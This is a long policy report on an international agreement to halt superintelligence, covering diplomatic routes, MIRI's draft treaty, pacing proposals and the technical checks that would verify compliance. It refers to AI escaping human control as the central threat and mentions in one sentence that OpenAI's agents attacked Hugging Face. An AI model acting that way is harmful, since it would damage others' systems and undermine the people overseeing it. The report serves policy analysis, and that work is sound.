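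Some people in the government therefore favour two stages, enikos.gr reported. Countries would first agree on standards, many of which already exist in some form, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would follow, and these officials expect the United States, China or both to resist it. Countries could complete the first stage in a year, but it would leave the companies roughly where the Seoul commitments left them in 2024, setting limits and checking their own compliance. It would be worth having mainly if it included the independent checks in Burnham's third principle, because negotiators could use the results in the second stage.

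Britain's best asset may be its fairly good relations with most of the countries it needs for an agreement. In September Burnham described Britain as a potential "honest broker" with close ties to Washington, an improving relationship with the EU and "decent relations" with China and India, according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting*.

India looks like the most promising early partner. At the Johannesburg summit its prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact on AI with effective human oversight and systems that outsiders can audit, which closely matches Burnham's first and third principles. Modi also called for open-source technology and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Burnham may find the call for open-source technology difficult, because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

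As a broker, Britain would also have to be clear about what it is offering. One Labour MP told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

### Routes outside the G20

Britain does not have to rely on the G20 alone. The table gives the main alternatives.

| Route | Members | Legal force | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Ten, including Britain, the US, the EU, France and Japan | None | China is not a member, and the network does not make policy |
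| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include Britain, the US, the EU, Canada and Japan | Binding on states that ratify it | It largely exempts research and national security |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all 193 UN members in the dialogue | None | Neither can restrict a developer, and military AI is outside their scope |
| Coalition of willing states | Whoever joins | Binding if members sign a treaty | The leading AI powers may stay out |

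As Lord Wood reminded Goldsmith in September, Britain chairs the network of institutes, officially called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, so they are best placed to turn Burnham's principles into procedures that give the same results in different countries. In that respect they could do for AI what the Basel committee did for banking. But they are mostly scientists without regulatory powers, and China may be hard to persuade to adopt a standard written without it.

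The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has the only binding international treaty specifically on AI. Britain signed it in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. They must also deal with the risks from private companies, though each party can choose how, and consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

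That clause concerns uses of AI, so it helps Hunt and Fairfax's case less than it appears to. The convention does not generally apply to research on systems that nobody can use yet, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States also need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A company could work towards superintelligence in its own laboratory for years without the convention applying. The parties could add a protocol on frontier research, and starting from an existing text would save some time, but they would still need to bring in China, which has not signed.

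Only the United Nations includes every government. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 independent scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. Poorer countries may trust the panel's findings more than those of a British institute, but the panel cannot recommend particular policies, and the dialogue ends in a summary of what governments said.

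The General Assembly could go further by opening negotiations on a treaty, and it can adopt the text by majority vote. Hunt lists the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the sale of conventional weapons, among the agreements Britain helped to negotiate. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which approved it by 154 votes to 3, with Russia and China abstaining. A similar vote on superintelligence could show how many countries wanted a ban, but it could not oblige any country to join.

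### A coalition of the willing

The letter of 11 September asked Burnham for a coalition of the willing, and at least one person familiar with the government's discussions has since used almost the same phrase. Another told Politico that a successful agreement would be a huge victory for the middle powers, countries such as Britain and Canada that are influential but not dominant.

The landmine treaty, also on Hunt's list, is the best example of how this could work. In October 1996 Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block progress. Fourteen months later, 122 states signed the treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. It still led most of the world to give up a weapon that many armies had considered ordinary. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the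 treaty because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never joined.

The same weakness would affect a coalition against superintelligence much sooner. A country that gives up landmines while its neighbour keeps them is at a disadvantage on one border, but if a country outside the coalition builds superintelligence, every member is, on Sobel's own account, in as much danger as before. Members would therefore need some way to influence the countries that stayed out.

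Britain and like-minded governments might have bargaining power, depending on who joined them. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other essential materials and parts. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could supply new equipment only to countries that accepted the rules. Without them, Britain and a few like-minded governments would have much less to bargain with. All three countries would be taking a real risk, since their companies earn a great deal from American and Chinese customers.

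A coalition of governments can be slow to act. The one supporting Ukraine has spent almost two years planning security arrangements for after the war, and they are still not in place. But Burnham could at least begin before the Manchester summit, because the royal prerogative allows him to invite other governments to treaty talks without an Act, a Commons vote or the agreement of the other G20 members.

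## What an agreement on superintelligence would contain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text so far that governments could use as a basis for treaty talks. It comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI could escape human control. Published in November 2025, it sets out fifteen articles with notes on each. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until the world could develop it without catastrophic risk, which the researchers think might take decades.

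The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, or the one in ControlAI's bill. The parties would therefore presume that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would have to count operations and chips, but not judge how intelligent a system was.

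### Who would run it

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. Both founding countries would have to agree to every decision. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency the head could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

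Britain would have very little say, because the council could amend the agreement by itself, while members outside it could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany a book, had a council of 15 that decided mostly by majority. Britain and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have had a seat.

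Scher and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that a small council can adapt faster and that only the United States and China are indispensable. But a British government that signed the later version would let two foreign powers rewrite its obligations, and Parliament might have no chance to object.

### Limits on training and chips

Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. For a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train existing models further, using up to 10^23 operations.

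The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold for the EU's special duties and the Sanders–Casar pause. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but not change them much. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the frontier because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable. They describe their numbers as guesses. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, as it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

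Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register them all. Owners would keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

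Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but most governments do not recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest copying the three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites.

### Research that would become illegal

A limit on compute would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI with less compute. Some of these advances are sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a seventh.

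Governments would have to ban or supervise research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

MIRI's draft restricts research far more than ControlAI's bill, which concentrates on automated research and four dangerous skills. Under MIRI's draft, a lecturer who taught students a forbidden method would be breaking the rules. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen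 bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. MIRI's drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say they see no way to avoid it here.

### Countries that stay out or leave

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. A country that joined could keep its chips and use them under supervision, which would be the main reason for a smaller state to sign.

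If there were credible evidence that any country was working towards superintelligence, a member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, members would have to try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. That is a weak basis, because the Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it. The council would review each strike afterwards, but both members must agree to its decisions, so either could block a finding against itself.

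A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making machines, and it would still face Protective Actions after it left. Scher and colleagues found nothing this strict in earlier treaties. A government determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips and risk Protective Actions.

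The articles contain no conditions for ending the halt, although the accompanying report suggests some. Researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked. Ending the halt would also require strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global supervision. The United States and China could raise the limits whenever they both wanted to, even if these conditions had not been met.

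### What the drafters concede

The drafters acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. A few researchers working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. Because the chips would still exist, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it.

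The draft's most serious problem is that it is already partly out of date. Scher and colleagues believed it would work if governments adopted it at once. It limits training new models much more strictly than running existing ones, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to advance AI research substantially. Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that today's models can. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could automate much of this research, an agreement would also have to control how people ran models, which would require far more intrusive checks. Negotiators in 2027 would have to write those rules largely from scratch.

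The report also describes how governments could build up to the full agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other essential services. They would then tell each other about their most powerful systems every year and give notice of large training runs, and would accept binding limits only later. Governments would give up much less by taking these early steps than by agreeing to a halt, and the steps have a good deal in common with the standards Burnham is proposing.

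### Shared standards

The leading example of a lighter design is the Manchester Compact, which includes incident reports and independent checks. States would give up little except some of their companies' secrecy and the freedom to attract developers with lax rules.

Governments that joined would learn from one another's accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, every member could have received a full account and checked its own companies for the same weakness. This would help against carelessness and concealment, but it would not stop a company that reported every incident, passed every test and went on to build a superintelligence.

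Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) similarly criticises testing before release and export controls, since neither deals with the danger Sobel described, a system that acts for itself. Standards could meet part of this objection if they required developers to stop when a test went badly. In September the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures, which could include such a rule. The United States and China did not endorse the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

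Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggests starting with a narrower agreement on the danger that every state shares, an AI that gets out of control. She would leave out jobs, personal freedoms and how far to favour companies, because governments disagree about them. By that reasoning, Burnham should drop his fourth principle, on public benefit. That could be a mistake, because this principle offers the most to countries with no frontier developers.

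### A limit on pace

Another option is to let development continue, but more slowly. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies should improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so his own company would have to slow down too. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation.

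Developers would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet set safety levels before going further. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was writing about legislation, but states could agree on the same wait in a treaty.

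Even if training took no time, a company could go through at most about four generations of models a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and 26 with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. States would give up some speed and would have to trust inspectors inside one another's companies. The wait would give people more time to check each model, but it would not limit how much better each generation could be. A company might also avoid the wait by calling a new model an update.

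A ceiling on training compute can also limit the pace of progress. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a ceiling would not stop progress by itself.

Whether a slower pace is enough depends mostly on what people could do with the extra time. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Scher and colleagues expect alignment to be much harder. If they are right, a 90-day wait would only postpone the disaster. Some companies hope that AI will do much of the safety research, but people might not be able to trust a system clever enough to help. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi also doubts that careful management is enough and calls even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

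Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A treaty would partly meet this objection, because governments would decide how long the wait lasted. They would still need their own experts to decide which models the wait applied to.

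### Three earlier treaties

The precedents that Hunt and Lord Clement-Jones cite for a prohibition include three treaties that worked in quite different ways.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it banned | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Making and using gases that damage the ozone layer, in stages |
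| How it defined the ban | Only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons | Any toxic chemical without a permitted purpose, plus lists of known ones | A list of named gases, each rated by the damage it does |
| Who gained | The five kept their weapons, and the others got access to nuclear power | Armies gave up a weapon of limited use, and chemical companies kept their trade | Companies with substitutes found new customers, and poorer countries got money and extra time |
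| What happened to those outside | India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons, as did North Korea, which left | They lost access to some chemicals | They could not trade the gases with members, and every state eventually joined |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would otherwise have been. But four countries built weapons outside it, and the penalties did not always last. Suppliers restricted nuclear trade with India after its first test in 1974, then exempted it in 2008. These failures have been tolerable because a few more nuclear states do not necessarily lead to a nuclear war. An agreement on superintelligence would have to prevent every such failure, if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligent system would be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

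Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can rely on a fixed threshold. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and because that amount is set by physics, it won't fall over time, whereas a limit on training compute would need constant revision. The IAEA was also more than a decade old when the treaty took effect, but an agreement on AI would have to create its inspectorate from nothing.

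The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the best model for a definition. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent not yet on the convention's lists. It was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical made to harm people. A treaty on AI could likewise combine a general ban with lists that experts update. Judging an AI system by its purpose would be harder, though, since a company could sincerely want to cure cancer and build a superintelligence to do it.

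The Montreal Protocol was most successful at drawing in countries that might have stayed out. Countries that refused to join lost trade, and poorer ones that joined got help from a fund. Members can also tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the result binds all of them. This procedure would suit a compute ceiling far better than waiting for each country to ratify a change. MIRI's draft includes the trade penalty, but its articles contain neither a fund nor a vote for ordinary members.

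The Montreal Protocol had an advantage that no ban on superintelligence would have, because companies could replace the gases in refrigerators and spray cans with other chemicals. Specialised AI models can replace general ones for some tasks, but nothing can replace the profits companies hope to earn from superintelligence.

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed only to cooperate on research into the ozone layer. Two years later they set limits on the chemicals that damage it. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that order. He would have governments set limits first and work out during the halt what would justify lifting them.

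### Lost benefits

The most natural objection to a prohibition is that people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also says that a pause is not feasible and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. If China signed an agreement and kept to it, that would largely remove the worry about authoritarian states, but he has good reason to doubt that this will happen.

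Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep today's AI, and that research on AI for medicine and other specific uses would continue. They add that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear power station. The 10% figure is a judgement, not a measurement, but even a much smaller chance of killing everyone would justify giving up a great deal.

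The claim that medical research would go on needs some qualification. By outside estimates, AlphaFold 2 took less than 10^22 operations to train, so scientists could have built it without permission. But ESM3, a protein-design model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24. Its developers would have needed an exemption, which either the United States or China could have vetoed.

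### Power in too few hands

A body that can inspect every large data centre, decide what scientists may study and approve attacks on other countries would be extremely powerful. A government could use the same registers of chips and researchers to control its own people. MIRI's researchers admit this risk but think the present course is worse, because if someone did manage to build and control a superintelligence, perhaps no more than ten people would command the most powerful technology in history.

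That is a fair answer to anyone who would rather do nothing, but it is not a reason for two governments to run the agreement. The earlier draft's council of 15 would spread power more widely but act somewhat more slowly. Negotiators could also let the small council handle emergencies and leave amendments and the review of any attack to all the members.

### Lifting the ban

A temporary halt could become permanent because nobody can agree that it is safe to end it. Finke examined how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end, and found none that set out the conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. Most describe only how one country may leave.

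He would therefore have the agreement expire after five years. Before then, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice, a third of the notice required in MIRI's draft, in case a rival outside the agreement was catching up.

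MIRI's draft could keep the halt in place after the danger had passed, while Finke's could end it before anyone had made superintelligence safe. Finke's seems riskier, because a single country that wanted to resume development could let the halt expire by refusing to extend it. Negotiators could reduce that risk by keeping the limits in force until the members agreed on conditions, and by making the organisation publish its progress every year.

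The conditions for ending the halt would be hard to write. A long period without accidents might only show that the halt was working, and someone who wanted to prolong it could cause an accident on purpose. Finke considers progress in safety research a better guide, although experts may disagree about how much is enough. He also expects AI companies to work hard to meet any condition on paper, whatever its purpose, so governments could not let them certify their own success.

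## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

Governments could not rely on one another's word, or on the companies'. If the United States halted its own AI developers, it would want proof that China's had stopped too, and China would want the same proof about American developers. Almost every proposal for providing that proof begins with counting AI chips.

### Why inspectors would look at compute

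Computing power is easier to find than an algorithm, which is an idea, or a trained model, whose files fit on a few hard drives. Inspectors would have little chance of finding either of those. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that large numbers of chips need buildings and a lot of electricity, that suppliers can refuse to sell them, and that engineers can count the operations they perform.

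The chips also come from very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, using ASML's machines, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. (A GPU is the kind of chip that most AI runs on.)

Some arithmetic shows how many chips a forbidden training run would take. At the precision developers commonly use for training, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of a real run waiting for data, so assume 40% utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement, would therefore take

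10^24 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 29,000 chip-days.

A thousand H100 chips would take about a month to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft agreement. Sixteen, the most the draft allows outside a registered site, would take about five years, but they would pass 10^22 operations, the level at which a developer must ask permission, in about 18 days. The limit on unregistered sites therefore makes the ceiling fairly hard to exceed, but it does little to stop developers from passing the lower threshold without permission.

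### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and delivery to a registered data centre. They would see production figures, serial numbers and shipping records. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years, because such factories are too large and complex. Chips are more likely to go missing on the way to the customer. In November President Trump ordered his third crackdown this year on companies suspected of passing Nvidia's chips to China illegally, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*.

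Timing a chip's replies could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A server in London could show that a chip is not in Shenzhen, but it would need other servers to tell whether the chip is in Manchester or Madrid. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

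American politicians already want similar checks on the location of AI chips to enforce their export controls. The Trump administration recommended exploring them in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). A bill to require them passed a House committee in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill contains a version of it, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

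Britain has a small part in this too. In November it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration promising joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The group includes the home countries of all three memory makers. It does not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, and China objects to exclusive groups of this kind, but a worldwide register would need all of them.

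Governments could start such a register for new chips fairly soon, but the chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. If those are roughly as powerful as H100s, about a thousand of them could reach MIRI's ceiling in a month.

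### Visiting declared data centres

Each government would declare where its chips are, and inspectors would count them on site. They could compare serial numbers with the factory's records and install cameras to make sure no chips left the building. No inspectorate exists yet to do this, but Scher and Thiergart say the work could begin immediately because it needs access more than new technology, and Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use.

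The inspectors' workload would depend on how small a site they had to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, about as much power as 10,000 H100s need. The same researchers put the number above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. Both figures cover data centres of every kind and are probably higher now. In Britain, the register of compute customers in ControlAI's bill would at least give inspectors a list to start from.

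Inspectors visiting a site can confirm that the chips are there, but not what they were used for before the visit. If nobody can establish this, inspectors could have the power cut and keep checking that the chips stay off. This is expensive for the owner, but it is the most reliable check.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s might cover only 2,000 square metres but would need rows of cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container.

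Electricity records also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night. This pattern is unusual, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines share it. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts.

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what is visible with the chip arithmetic above, and assumes that chips stay equally busy at sites of every size. The last column uses a ceiling of 10^27 operations, which Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and his co-authors proposed in 2025.

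| H100s at the site | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A huge site, difficult to hide | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hospital's | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10 months | 790 years |

Under the higher ceiling, satellites could find nearly every site big enough to matter. MIRI's researchers wanted a lower ceiling for an extra margin of safety, but it would make cheating much harder to detect, because satellites would miss sites that could break the agreement within a month.

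All this applies only to buildings that nobody has tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government was hiding a site with 10,000 chips, or even 100,000. They add that intelligence agencies may see more than public researchers can. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should put most of their effort into tracking chips instead of hunting for buildings, which seems right.

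### Checking what the chips are doing

MIRI's draft lets companies keep running existing models but not train large new ones, so inspectors at a declared site would have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Researchers have made progress on this in 2026.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained 17 different models, ran them, or did unrelated work. Their software identified the type of work correctly 97% of the time, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable because the chip regularly pauses to update the model's values, which changes its power use. When the researchers disguised the training in four ways, the software still detected at least 99% of it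 under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it detected only 48% to 88% until they added a rule designed for that case.

That approach needs examples of cheating to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by using only recordings of permitted work and raising an alarm whenever the current looked different from them. This monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in its main test, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. If that rate held, though, a data centre with 10,000 chips and a sensor on each would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would need a way to choose which to investigate.

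Kimpson's monitor also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors could test the monitor with training they arranged, but this exposes only some faults. Each experiment used one chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million adjustable values, so nobody yet knows how well either method would work in a full data centre.

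Chips also report their own power use, temperature and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to recognise training without slowing the chips down. Kimpson puts the method's accuracy at 98% across nine types of chip. But the owner's software supplies the readings, so a cheating government could falsify them.

Inspectors could also check a company's records by repeating some of the work. Suppose a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors recompute k of them, chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one false record is

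1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 1% of a data centre's records are false, checking 300 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whether the data centre handled a million requests or a trillion. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could run these checks continuously for a large AI service. The method catches false records, but it cannot reveal work that the company never recorded.

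A device on the data centre's outside connections could fill part of that gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one that would store hashes of everything that passes through. Hashes are short codes that identify data without revealing it. Inspectors could later ask for the original data and check whether it produced the same codes. They would still need another way to confirm that the building had no hidden connection.

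Mechanisms inside the chips could eventually be the most precise way to check compliance. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that a chip could certify the size of a computing job or the hours it ran without disclosing the job itself. Today's chips already count operations, but their makers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a hostile owner. Britain has paid for some of the research on better ones through ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk science, which commissioned a 2025 study of a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and record its work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

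New chips with built-in meters would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough are in use. If work began now, inspectors could not rely on them before the middle of 2032, two years after some of Lord Leong's experts think AI could exceed human capabilities. Ansari would accept chips that can be tampered with, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, which is roughly the standard the IAEA applies to nuclear sites.

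### Interviews and whistleblowers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate kinds of evidence that governments could combine. Three are technical: features inside the chips, devices on the network, and physical sensors. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues thought that states could probably get round the technical kinds until researchers had made substantial progress, but that governments could start using the human kinds with little preparation.

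An interviewer can ask an engineer what she worked on last month and compare her answer with her colleagues' answers and the company's records. A whistleblower can reveal a hidden site that satellites would miss. How often someone would report a secret project is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each of 100 people had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it is 63%. For a project of ten people, it is less than 10%. In an authoritarian state, where an informant might be imprisoned or killed, each person's chance of reporting could be far lower.

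Britain could protect its own whistleblowers without waiting for a treaty, though ControlAI's draft would first need its immunity clause corrected.

### A limit that shrinks every year

Better training methods will weaken any limit based on counting chips, as they do the EU's compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a result that takes 10^24 operations now would take

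10^24 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^22

operations in three years. The 16 unregistered chips that would have needed five years could do it in less than ten weeks. To keep the original margin, governments would have to cut the permitted number of unregistered chips to a third every year, from 16 to about five, then two, then less than one.

The true rate is uncertain. The figure of three comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others, whose margin of error ran from about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei guessed about four in early 2025. After three years, the same result would still need about 1.7 × 10^23 operations at the slow end of Ho's range, but only about 7 × 10^21 at the fast end, few enough that a developer would no longer have to ask permission under MIRI's draft. These estimates predate the present use of AI agents in research, so the current rate may be higher.

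MIRI's draft would restrict the research behind these gains, but small-scale research is the hardest activity for inspectors to check. Someone who tests a new training method on a handful of chips does not need a registered data centre or an unusual amount of power. Scher and colleagues think the problem is eased somewhat because few people can do such work, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and governments could interview them. Inspectors at medium-sized training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Even if they found none, they could not be sure that everyone had complied.

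### Training spread over many sites

A developer can divide a training run between data centres in different countries that need to exchange data only occasionally. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion adjustable values over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, and nobody knows whether the method can scale to the largest ones.

If a training run were divided among several cloud companies, each site might look harmless by itself. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Krys et al., 2025) says such a run would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information. An international register could add up each customer's use across all the companies, which no national register can do. It would not help with chips that were never registered.

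Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. A group could still send customers their answers, but it could not take part efficiently in a larger training run. Engineers could probably impose this limit with small changes to existing equipment. Ansari is more doubtful, because some distributed training methods now need only about a hundredth of the usual traffic between chips.

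### Running models that already exist

Inspectors who have ruled out training still do not know what a running model is being used for. Power sensor readings may be much the same for an AI agent designing its own successor as for one answering customers' questions. AISI's warning to Burnham was mostly about AI doing AI research, so an agreement would leave much of the danger unchecked if inspectors could not distinguish these uses.

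The limit on unregistered chips would not solve this either. A model with 300 billion adjustable values needs about two operations per value for every token it writes. Sixteen H100s running it at only 10% utilisation would produce about 2,700 tokens a second, enough for some 50 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small sites together might match one large one without any of them being big enough to detect.

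At declared sites, inspectors could examine samples of what the agents were asked to do and what they wrote. That would work much better than measuring power, but it would mean reading the company's research. For open-weight models on private machines, inspectors would have nobody to ask for these samples, and governments could do little except keep track of the chips.

### Inspection and secrecy

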